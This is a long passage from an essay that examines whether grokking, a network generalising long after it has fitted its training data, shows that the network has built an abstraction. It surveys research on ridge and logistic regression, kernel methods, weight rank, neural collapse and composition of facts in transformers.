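Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that grokking happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. They showed that the model fits its training data early, that its test loss stays high long afterwards, and that its test loss eventually becomes arbitrarily small. Because their result concerns test loss, it doesn't depend on a definition of accuracy, unlike the previous example.

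In their simplest case, there is literally nothing to abstract, because the right answer to every input is zero. The student has *m* fixed features and *n* training examples, with *m* much larger than *n*. Gradient descent quickly corrects the part of its weights that lies in directions the training examples cover. The rest has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. Until this part has shrunk, its random starting values add noise to every answer on a new input.

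For example, take the default settings of their experiments: 1,000 features, 100 training examples, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The training examples leave 900 directions untouched, and with starting weights of the standard size these contribute about

test loss ≈ 0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)^(2*t*)

This takes about 22,500 steps to fall below 0.01, while the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 500. Cutting weight decay to a tenth raises the 22,500 steps to about 225,000 but hardly changes the time the training loss takes. The delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, which is close to what Manir and Rupa measured in neural networks.

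The student's answers improve here because it loses its random starting values. No new structure forms during the wait, and the formula shows no sudden change. The test loss starts falling at the first step and looks like a plateau followed by a drop only when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The theorem for other teachers is less extreme because the student has to learn something from its examples. The proof requires enough examples and a teacher that the fixed features can reproduce exactly. Xu and colleagues warn that very weak weight decay may prevent generalisation altogether if the answers contain noise or the features cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

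### Noise that almost separates the data

Neither model reproduces the rise in test loss that often comes before grokking. A third linear model, logistic regression, does so without weight decay. It learns to sort examples into two categories with increasing confidence. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) studied it on examples that form two clouds. One direction separates the clouds, and all the others contain only noise.

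The model can become more confident about its training examples by increasing its weight *b* on the useful direction or its weights *S* on the noise. Only increasing *b* helps with new examples. Test accuracy depends on the ratio of |*b*| to σ|*S*|, where σ is the strength of the noise. Accuracy is 84% when the ratio is 1 and 98% when the ratio is 2.

Whether the model eventually generalises depends on the number of noise directions per training example:

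- Above one half, some combination of the noise directions almost certainly puts every training example on the correct side. Both *b* and *S* then grow indefinitely at comparable rates, so test accuracy never reaches 100%.
- Below one half, almost certainly no such combination exists. *S* levels off while *b* keeps growing, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

(Both statements are exact only for very large datasets.)

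Grokking occurs just below one half, where the noise can almost separate the training examples. There, *S* becomes very large before it levels off, and does so quickly if the noise is strong. Because *b* grows only like the logarithm of time, it takes extremely long to catch up with *S*. If *S* levels off at twice the size, the time needed is roughly squared, so 1,000 steps become about a million.

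Physicists call this kind of delay critical slowing down. A system near the boundary between two outcomes can stay close to the wrong one for a long time before it moves to the right one. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near such boundaries, though they say they can't show this rigorously. The conjecture would fit Power and colleagues' finding that the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks towards the size at which networks stop generalising.

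This model only had to give enough weight to a direction that was available as an input from the start. It didn't need to represent how the two categories were related. A defender of the abstraction-layer claim might still say that the model learned something general, namely which direction matters, and that is true in a weak sense.

### Gaussian processes and concealed inputs

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui looked for grokking in Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new input from the known answers for similar inputs. It measures similarity with a formula called a kernel, and training adjusts the kernel's settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance.

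Miller and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a sine wave, using a kernel with just two adjustable settings. They trained it from three starting points and saw grokking from only one, where the model already fitted the training data well but was needlessly complex. Training then slowly moved it towards a simpler fit. The model's features aren't strictly fixed, because changing the kernel changes what counts as similar, but two adjustable numbers leave little room for an abstraction layer.

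They also made a linear regression model grok, though they had to arrange the conditions carefully. The model had two training examples and four features, only one of them useful. Its starting weight was 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the other three. Training accuracy was well above test accuracy from about pass 20 to pass 1,000, and the gap had closed by about pass 2,000, although test accuracy didn't reach 100% in every run. This shows that such a delay is possible, but it is weak evidence that such delays are common.

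When the researchers removed the penalty on complexity, neither the linear regression nor the Gaussian process classifiers grokked. The researchers suggest that grokking occurs when a model can easily reach a complicated solution that fits the training data, while a penalty slowly pushes it towards a simpler one. They don't claim that grokking only happens this way, and some models do grok without weight decay.

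In another experiment, they trained small neural networks on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and added 10 to 40 random bits to each input, a method they call concealment. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. The arithmetic relations were the same each time, so the extra delay came from inputs the network had to learn to ignore. They think the extra bits give the network more ways to memorise without adding many ways to generalise.

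### Why modular addition needs new features

The defender can reasonably reply that these models may produce the same curve as grokking on arithmetic for a different reason. In the three linear models, fixed features are enough for the task. If they aren't enough for modular addition, a network that groks it must have learned new ones, and we can't infer from the linear models how long that takes.

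Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, give a mathematical reason to think that fixed features aren't enough. They studied kernel methods, which predict from a similarity measure chosen before training and so can't learn new features. They focused on those that treat all symbols alike, performing equally well however the symbols in the table are shuffled. A large class of neural networks also has this property at the start of training, because their weights are random and have no bias toward any particular symbol.

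Such a method has to do equally well on the real addition table and on every shuffled version of it. These tables vary too much for any single set of fixed features to suit them all. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that unless the method has seen at least a certain fraction of the table, which is the same for tables of any size, its average squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

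Networks that learn features can do better. The table for addition modulo *p* has *p*² cells, and a two-layer network that fits its training data with a suitably simple solution needs only about *p*^(5/3) of them to generalize, ignoring constants and logarithms. That share of the table, about 1/*p*^(1/3), halves each time *p* grows eightfold.

They also prove that kernel methods based on a wide enough network can fit the training data perfectly. Together, these results explain why a network that still relies on its starting features memorises the training data but doesn't generalise. In their experiments, the features changed little before the network had fitted its training data and much more afterwards. Smaller starting weights could eliminate the delay before generalisation.

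The proof leaves two gaps. First, the lower bound applies to squared error, and a model with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues say that a similar bound for classification errors remains unproven. Second, they prove that a good solution exists and would generalise, but they verify only by experiment that gradient descent finds it, as Xu and colleagues point out.

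### Grokking without a neural network

The best evidence for the defender comes from a method that isn't a neural network at all. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used recursive feature machines, which separate fitting the data from learning features. The method repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel method.
2. Measure which combinations of inputs the fitted model's outputs respond to most.
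3. Rescale the inputs to emphasise those combinations, then start again.

They applied it to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training accuracy was 100% and training loss was zero from the first round, because every round fits the training data exactly. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat. Then both improved sharply, and test accuracy reached 100%.

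The accuracy threshold can't explain this jump, because the test loss was also flat and then fell. Mallinar and colleagues checked whether averaging the loss over 61 possible answers was hiding steady progress, but the loss on the correct answer alone followed the same curve.

The learned features, however, improved steadily from the start. The method stores them in a table with a row and a column for every input symbol. Part of this table gradually became circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted by one place, as in this small example:

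| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In such a table, the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference on the clock, or only on their sum in a mirror-image version. The method began with arbitrary symbols and no information about their order, so it learned this relation among them. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only when the numbers are rearranged by powers of 2.

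Mallinar and colleagues tested whether the pattern mattered by transforming the inputs with circulant matrices built from random numbers. An ordinary kernel method, which learns no features, then generalised without repeated rounds and did better than the recursive method. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes on the original inputs.

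So on this task, learning a relational structure determines when the model generalises. This supports the cause claim for modular arithmetic more cleanly than most neural network experiments do, because the training loss is always zero and no weight decay removes memorised answers.

The same experiment counts against Jen D.'s explanation for the long wait, that a network has to adjust its weights carefully to avoid forgetting its training data. The recursive method refits all of its training data exactly in every round, so it can't forget any. It still shows a delay, because useful features take several rounds to form.

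A theorem in the paper connects these features to the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. It shows that a kernel method with suitable circulant features computes modular subtraction with waves, much as the transformer computes addition, and the argument for addition is nearly identical. The theorem assumes that the features are already there and that the method has seen the whole table, so *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) overstates the result when it describes it as a proof that the recursive method learns such features. The evidence that the method finds them by itself is experimental. The 2026 paper also reports a follow-up by Tomàs Bernal and colleagues, who conclude that recursive feature machines generalise on algebraic tasks by recovering symmetries in the data.

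### What a learning curve can reveal

The claim that building an abstraction causes grokking therefore does not explain all grokking, but it remains plausible for modular arithmetic. Test accuracy can rise late because the training examples barely cover some directions, because random starting weights decay slowly, because noise nearly separates the data, or because features take a long time to form. Only slow feature formation involves anything like an abstraction, and all four causes can produce similar accuracy curves.

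The loss curves can help narrow down why test accuracy jumps. If test loss falls steadily while accuracy stays low, the accuracy threshold may explain the jump. If test loss is flat or rising, the threshold can't be the whole explanation. But a flat or rising test loss doesn't show that features are forming, since test loss also rises in the logistic model, which can't form features.

A model may also learn good features without grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) trained networks on modular addition and on a physics task. With the data, architecture and regularisation fixed, changing only the scale of the starting weights turned steady learning into grokking. For modular addition, the change came at a scale of about 0.4, if grokking means a delay longer than the time needed to fit the training data. According to the paper's subtitle, the two kinds of run have the "same features" in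 different encodings.

A late jump in the curve doesn't by itself justify Jen D.'s inference that the network has built an abstraction layer. Decoded networks provide much better evidence, because researchers could examine their structure directly and see what happened when they removed it or supplied it in advance.

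## Does a drop in the rank of the weights mean that the network has abstracted?

Jen D.'s evidence from inside the network is the falling rank of its weights, interpreted as a sign of "fewer features" and therefore of an abstraction layer. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what a matrix loses when its rank falls.

### Rank and singular values

Each matrix in the table turns a pair of numbers into another pair.

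| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) | 4 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.19 |
| (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 4 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three matrices multiply the pair (1, 1) by 4, but they multiply (1, −1) by 2, 0.2 and 0 respectively. These factors are the singular values, which measure how much a matrix scales its input along each of several perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero.

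The output of the rank-1 matrix depends only on the sum of the two inputs. It maps (5, 1) and (3, 3) to the same pair, so every later layer produces the same result for both. Losing rank means losing some differences between inputs, and whether that counts as abstraction depends on which differences are lost.

Trained weights rarely produce singular values of exactly zero. The middle matrix has rank 2, for example, though it behaves almost like the last one. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, therefore used a smoother measure, the effective rank. They divided each singular value by the total to get shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

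effective rank = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

This measure is largest when all the singular values are equal and zero when only one is nonzero. It was also divided by the number of singular values so that matrices of different sizes could be compared. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change it.

### Rank during grokking

The paper is a longer account of the work that Jen D. cites. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, using mostly the same settings as Nanda and colleagues, and tracked the singular values of its weight matrices.

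| Share of the table used for training | Weight decay | Generalisation | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | none during the run | no low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1.0 | late and sudden | falls as test loss drops |
| 70% | none | gradual | falls |
| 90% | none | yes, as the rank falls | low from early in training |

Yunis and colleagues report that in the run that grokked, the drop in test loss coincided "precisely" with the fall in rank. They show this in plots but don't calculate a correlation. The curves average three random seeds that generalised at noticeably different times, so they can't show whether one change came slightly before the other.

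On this task, the fall in rank isn't independent evidence. Yunis and colleagues point out that it follows from Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding, since the network's five circles take up only ten directions. The effective rank describes the same circles in less detail, but researchers can calculate it even for networks they can't decode.

It is also doubtful that low rank means "fewer features", because rank measures the number of independent directions, not how much the network has learned. The ten directions hold the positions of all 113 numbers on five circles, and someone could reasonably count that as two features, five, ten or 113.

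An experiment with photographs gives better evidence that rank reflects content. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, but the effective rank of the inner layers was low with the true labels and much higher with the random ones. The images were the same, so the difference came from how the labels related to them. They suggest that the network with true labels could use what images of a category have in common. This helps Jen D.'s case because it connects low rank with shared structure.

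But rank also falls in networks that never grok. Yunis and colleagues saw it decline as they trained four such networks: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. They concede that they don't know exactly how low rank relates to generalisation, and that "high-rank solutions might also generalize".

Other researchers disagree about the timing. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) followed networks on two language-like tasks, one with nested brackets and one that turns commands into sequences of actions. In one bracket run, the three largest singular values of an attention matrix started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. But the gap between the top two was still small when the networks grokked and kept growing long afterwards, so the paper calls it a consequence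 of grokking. In modular arithmetic, the paper expects the gap to come before grokking.

*Deep Grokking* (2024) measured the rank of a network's internal vectors instead of its weights. When test accuracy improved in several stages, this rank often fell, rose and fell again. A single drop that marks when an abstraction forms is therefore too simple a description of those runs.

Forcing the rank down could help to test whether a fall in rank causes generalisation. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) used an explicit penalty to lower the rank, and found that this could speed up grokking when training data were scarce. The paper still states that it has not established a causal link between the two.

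### Why weight decay lowers the rank

Weight decay strongly tends to remove directions, whatever they represent. Suppose several layers follow one another with nothing in between, so that together they multiply the input by a single matrix. For this matrix to have a singular value *s* in some direction, the layers' strengths in that direction must multiply to *s*.

Weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights. If two layers together give a direction a strength of *s*, the sum is smallest when each layer has a strength of √*s*, and the sum is then *s* + *s* = 2*s*. With *L* layers, each has a strength of *s*^(1/*L*), and the sum is *L* · *s*^(2/*L*). The table compares two ways of dividing a total strength of 4 between two directions.

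| Number of layers | Cost of strength *s* | Strengths 4 and 0 | Strengths 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*² | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 2*s* | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3*s*^(2/3) | 7.6 | 9.5 |

Spreading the strength over both directions can reduce the weight penalty in a single layer, but with three layers the penalty is lower when all the strength is in one direction.

This example is a tie for two layers, but weight decay still removes their weak directions. For one layer, the penalty *s*² flattens near zero, so weight decay pushes less on a direction as it shrinks, whereas for two layers it pushes equally hard however small *s* gets. A direction therefore remains only if strengthening it lowers the training loss enough to offset that push. Otherwise it shrinks to zero.

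This calculation does not depend on what a direction means. Weight decay will preserve a circle of numbers if it helps to fit the training data, and will do the same for a rule for recognising cows by the grass behind them. The result is exact only for linear layers, and most networks apply a non-linear step between layers. But attention multiplies two of its weight matrices directly, so the argument applies to that part of a transformer. In the larger networks, Yunis and colleagues found that more weight decay generally lowered the effective rank, and that too much made the weights collapse towards zero.

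*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a later thesis, treats the preference for simple solutions partly as a problem. A network with few features may depend on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, so having fewer features does not always mean that the network has learned a higher-order truth. The thesis reports a method that makes networks learn more varied features and overcomes such correlations in simple settings.

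Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity. Junior, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that grokking depends on which kind training enforces, such as low rank or sparsity (using few connections). In many of their runs without weight decay, the model generalised even though the total size of the weights grew.

### A tree of categories in a few directions

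Low rank can certainly preserve relations between categories. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) showed this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied networks with two linear layers that learn which properties belong to which things. Here is a small example of the kind they used:

| | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
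|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **canary** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **salmon** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **oak** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **rose** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest singular value of this table is 2.65, and its direction describes the average living thing. The next is 1.73, and its direction separates animals from plants. The last two are both 1, and their directions complete a family tree by separating the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

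If the weights start small and each thing appears equally often, the network learns each direction separately, along the curve

*a*(*t*) = *s* · e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *a*(*t*) is the strength the network has given the direction by time *t*, *s* is the singular value in the data, *a*₀ is the small starting strength, and τ sets the speed of learning. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at *s*. It is halfway there at

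*t* = (τ/2*s*) · ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and *a*₀ = 0.001, the halfway times are about 1.5 for the average living thing, 2.2 for the split between animals and plants, and 3.5 for the last two splits. The network therefore learns the broad distinction before the finer ones, each in a fairly sudden step.

Between the second step and the last, the network has roughly rank 2. It then produces the same output for the canary and the salmon (each grows, moves, half flies and half swims) and a different output for the oak. This is close to what Jen D. means by encoding relationships between groups of data, and the network does it with only two directions.

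The resemblance to grokking is limited, though. Each step improves the network's answers on its training data, and the network doesn't fit those data until the last step ends. Saxe and colleagues were explaining staged learning, so their curve shows no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The number of strong directions also rises as the network learns, but falls during grokking.

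### Categories that end up equally far apart

The tree disappears if the network has to name each thing instead of listing its properties, because the correct answers no longer make a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The table of those answers has a single 1 in each row, in a different column for each thing, so its four singular values are all equal.

In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described a state this can lead to, which they named neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers had fitted their training data. The internal vectors of images in the same category drew together around a common centre, and these centres became equally spaced.

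The angle between the centres follows from simple algebra. Measure each centre from the average of all *K* centres, and scale it to length 1. These vectors add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine *c*, so the squared length of their sum gives

0 = *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, and therefore *c* = −1/(*K* − 1)

With four categories, the cosine is −1/3 and the centres are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They span three dimensions, however many neurons the layer has.

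A fully collapsed network has low rank and no longer represents how its categories relate, so the canary is exactly as far from the salmon as from the oak. If roses and tulips are both labeled "flower", the network also represents them identically. This is abstraction in one sense, because everything that distinguishes one flower from another is lost. It fits Jen D.'s phrase about an abstraction of answers "within that category", but it is the opposite of encoding relationships between groups.

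Collapse is also a serious candidate for explaining grokking. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved a limit on how often a classifier errs on new examples. For examples of one category, the chance of an error is at most the sum, over every rival category, of

1 / (1 + *m*²/*v*)

where *m* is the distance from the category's centre to the boundary with that rival (or zero if the centre is on the wrong side), and *v* is the average squared distance of new examples from their centre. Suppose there are ten categories and *m*²/*v* is 9 for every rival. The limit is then 9 × 0.1 = 90%, which guarantees almost nothing. If the spread *v* shrinks to a tenth, the limit drops to about 10%.

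They then analysed how fast the spread shrinks on the training data. Depending on the strength of weight decay, this shrinking can take far longer than fitting the data. If the spread shrinks on new examples at the same time, accuracy on them can rise late in training.

This would support a version of the cause claim in which a late change in the representation produces the delay. But the limit contains only each category's centre, spread and boundaries. The theorem holds whether or not canaries are near salmon, so on this account a network could generalise late without representing how its categories are related.

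Neural collapse in its complete form can't describe every network that groks, because the decoded arithmetic network doesn't fit it. In a fully collapsed network, every pair of the 113 answers would have a cosine of −1/112, and their centres would need 112 directions. The arithmetic network uses ten. If its five frequencies counted equally, the cosine would be about 0.5 for the most similar pairs of answers and about −0.4 for the answers 0 and 1. Its low rank comes from keeping a particular set of relations between the answers.

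### A ratio that rises before the jump

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured part of this change directly. ILDR stands for Inter/Intra-class Distance Ratio, which Golwala calculated from test examples at the second-to-last layer:

ILDR = average squared distance between the centres of two categories / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

Golwala counted the ratio as risen once it passed 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio passed this threshold an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250. In a single run on rearrangements of five objects, the ratio passed the threshold at step 5,400 and test accuracy reached 95% at step 20,200.

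So the internal vectors begin to separate before the network is generalising well, but not necessarily before test accuracy starts to jump. In a separate set of five runs, test accuracy had already reached 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99% 200 steps after the signal, compared with about 1% for guessing. Some of the lead is probably the time the jump takes.

Golwala also reports that the lead vanished when the training set was 40% or 50% of the table. We can't learn much from those runs, because they reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100. The signal couldn't occur before step 3,000, which left almost no time for it to come first.

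In another experiment, Golwala changed the training settings when the signal appeared. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average, and tripling it brought grokking forward to step 5,000. Weight decay evidently still matters once the categories have started to separate. But the experiment changed the optimiser's settings rather than the geometry, so it can't show that the separation itself causes the jump. The description is also confusing, since it says the changes lasted only 500 steps, and it's hard to see how that could delay grokking by over 10,000.

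The ratio averages over all pairs, so it can't show which categories are related. Suppose the centres of the four living things all have length 1 and add up to zero. The table gives squared distances for two possible arrangements.

| | Equally spaced | Arranged as a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Canary to salmon | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| Oak to rose | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| Any animal to any plant | 2.67 | 3.60 |
| Average over all six pairs | 2.67 | 2.67 |

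If the examples are equally spread out around their centres, the arrangement that encodes the family tree has the same ratio as the one that has erased it. Golwala's measurements therefore support the idea that categories become distinct during grokking, which is weaker than the claim about relations. To test that claim, researchers would need to publish the distance between each pair of categories and compare it with how the categories are related.

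Collapse is rarely complete in practice, and what remains can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five pairs and trained a network on only the five combined labels. Its internal vectors appeared to collapse into five groups. Yet by clustering the small differences that remained within each group, the researchers recovered the ten original categories with 93% accuracy on test images. The network had kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the combined labels. This wasn't a grokking experiment, but it suggests that a low effective rank doesn't prove the finer structure has gone, because weak directions can still carry information.

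### A deep network that needs fewer layers

The most literal test of whether an abstraction layer appears would be to watch the layers of a deep network as it groks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on half the table for each of the four arithmetic operations modulo 97, and examined it at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

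Their main measure approximates Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so they estimated it in stages. They replaced every weight with one of four levels, according to which quarter of its layer's weights it belonged to, and cut each matrix into blocks of 4 by 4. Each kind of block has a known score, based on how often very small, randomly chosen programs produce it. The total is

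complexity = sum over the different kinds of block of (score of the block + log₂ of the number of times it occurs)

A block that occurs 1,000 times adds only about 10 more to the total than a block that occurs once. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor doesn't lower the total, because the four levels are relative.

Complexity stayed high while the network memorised, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at the end. Effective rank fell at the same time, and the embeddings formed a ring. When Zhang and colleagues trained on random answers, complexity stayed high, and when they shuffled the weights of a grokked network, complexity returned almost to its starting level. These controls make it fairly clear that the complexity measure detects an arrangement in the weights.

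DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *The complexity dynamics of grokking*. They found that a network's complexity rises as it memorises and then falls as it generalises. Without regularisation, their networks remained complex and didn't generalise.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which layers the grokked network needed. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, so researchers can skip a layer by passing that list on unchanged. Skipping attention in the early or late layers ruined the network's accuracy, but skipping it in the middle layers made almost no difference. During memorisation, the parts that influenced the answer had been scattered across all 48 layers.

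The general pattern is plausible, but the exact number of idle layers is uncertain. The main text says that layers 16 to 31 can be skipped, while an appendix says the network bypasses roughly layers 4 to 44. Another appendix discusses a 12-layer model that the description of the experiments doesn't mention.

By either count, the network finished with fewer working layers than it had used to memorise. A defender can fairly reply that Jen D. never meant "layer" literally, and that abstraction often consists of leaving things out. The concept of a triangle, for instance, leaves out size and colour. On that reading, the fall in complexity shows only that the network has left things out, not that it has gained a second level from which to examine the first, as a place to "talk to itself" would require.

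Grokking doesn't require idle layers either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer, which had no middle layers to skip, and saw the same jump in accuracy and fall in complexity. Very deep networks seem to skip layers when they learn a solution that a shallow network could also implement.

They also built a much simpler model to illustrate how simplification might lead to generalisation. It describes each of the two input numbers as 97 waves and has a weight for every pairing of a wave from the first number with a wave from the second, which makes 9,409 weights. The model repeatedly fits the data and deletes every weight below a threshold. For addition, only pairings of waves with the same frequency are useful, so the deletions can leave only 97 weights.

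In this model, simplification and abstraction are hard to separate because the remaining weights express the rule for addition. But Zhang and colleagues wrote the deletion rule into the model, and they say that applying the same explanation to ordinary transformers is a hypothesis. The model also has no additional layer, since the 97 remaining weights compute the answer directly.

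## Do grokked models apply their rules to new cases?

Someone who understands a rule can apply it to facts that played no part in learning it. Modular arithmetic is a weak test of this, because the test problems use the same numbers as the training problems, in new pairs. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, by Wang, Yue and colleagues, presents a harder test. This paper is the conference version of the 2024 one behind Jen D.'s remark about a "grokked GPT3".

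### Atomic and inferred facts

Wang and colleagues invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, which link it to randomly chosen entities. This makes 40,000 atomic facts. Two atomic facts that share an entity can yield an inferred fact. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964.

This task is called composition. The network receives three arbitrary symbols for "Barack", "wife" and "born in", and must output the symbol for 1964 without writing down any intermediate step. Michelle, whom the question doesn't mention, is called the bridge entity.

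The training set contained every atomic fact, but only 95% of them, the practised facts, contributed to inferred facts in training. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The in-distribution test used new combinations of practised facts, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of isolated facts.

An eight-layer transformer, trained on 7.2 inferred facts for every practised fact, fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts never exceeded 9.2% up to that point, but became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, which is a clear case of grokking. Its accuracy on isolated facts was still zero when training stopped at 2 million steps. Networks with 24 and 36 layers showed the same pattern.

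The ratio of inferred to atomic facts strongly affected the delay. Wang and colleagues found that at a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations of practised facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so there was no delay. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made little difference. They conclude that the delay depends on the distribution of the data, not its size, and present this as a correction to theories based on a critical training-set size.

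The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the ratio measures roughly what Power and colleagues varied, the share of a table that the network trains on. Each bridge entity has about 19 practised facts, so the 38,000 practised facts allow about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 inferred facts. The training set contains 38% of these at a ratio of 7.2 and 95% at a ratio of 18.

### Why composition fails on isolated facts

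Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the network combines facts. With the logit lens, they applied the network's output weights to a vector from a middle layer to see which symbol that vector most resembled. With causal tracing, they replaced one internal vector with the vector from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

The grokked network finds the birth year of Barack's wife in two steps. Its lower layers look up his wife, so that by layer 5 the internal vector resembles the symbol for Michelle. Its upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth.

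The bridge entity was already present at layer 5 when the network had only just fitted its training data, but had very little influence on the answer. That influence grew smoothly during the delay. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly memorised the inferred facts directly, and that the second step formed gradually in the upper layers.

They explain the change with Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything means storing 313,600 facts, of which 40,000 are atomic and 273,600 inferred. The two-step method stores each atomic fact at most twice, for a maximum of 80,000. At a ratio of 18, memorising means storing 724,000 facts, while the maximum for the two-step method is still 80,000, so training favours the two-step method more strongly.

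The need for two copies also explains the failure. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored in the lower ones. Training on inferred facts puts a copy of the practised facts into the upper layers, but not the isolated facts, because no training example needs them in the second step. When Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts, the correct bridge entity still appeared at layer 5, but the upper layers didn't hold the fact needed for the second step.

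### Why comparison succeeds

In the comparison task, an atomic fact gives the value of an attribute, such as a person's age, and an inferred fact states which of two people is younger. The dataset had 1,000 entities, 20 attributes and 20 possible values, and 10% of the atomic facts were isolated. The network grokked again, but it also generalised to the isolated facts.

The difference is that the network can look up both ages at once in its lower layers, then compare them in its upper layers. The lower layers store every atomic fact, whether practised or isolated, so the network needs only one copy of each.

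The values were arbitrary symbols, so the network could learn their order only from the training comparisons. This is good evidence for the relation claim, and it comes from outside modular arithmetic. But the network had already compared the same 20 values many times, which made the test easier, even though it had never compared these particular people on this attribute. The experiment doesn't test whether the network could fit a new value into the order.

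### The contest with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Jen D. cites a harder version of the comparison task, on which the small transformer beat two leading commercial models of the time. To make the task harder, Wang and colleagues removed the isolated facts about some people's ages from the training set and added some comparisons between those people and people whose ages were known.

Suppose Ann is older than Ben, Ben is 40, Carl is 38, and Carl is older than Dora. Then Ann must be older than Dora, although nobody has stated either woman's age. To compare Ann with Dora, a model has to find the facts about Ben and Carl among thousands of irrelevant ones.

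Wang and colleagues trained the transformer on 563,000 facts covering all 20 attributes. They gave the commercial models facts about one attribute, in English, as part of the question. These models received either all of these facts or a smaller selection that was enough to answer the question. With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Facts supplied | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, written reasoning |
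|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 5,400, in the question | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 28,200, in the question | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 5,400, in the question | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Grokked transformer | 563,000, through training | 99.3% | not applicable |

Gemini scored below chance with written reasoning largely because it often answered that the question couldn't be determined, which counted as wrong. It gave that answer in 70.7% of its responses when it had all the facts.

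This result doesn't show that the small transformer had greater general ability. It had been trained on these facts for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the commercial models had to search a long list they had never encountered. The transformer could process only the symbols used in this task, so it couldn't have handled the English version. Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence that storing knowledge in a model's weights is valuable. Both commercial models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

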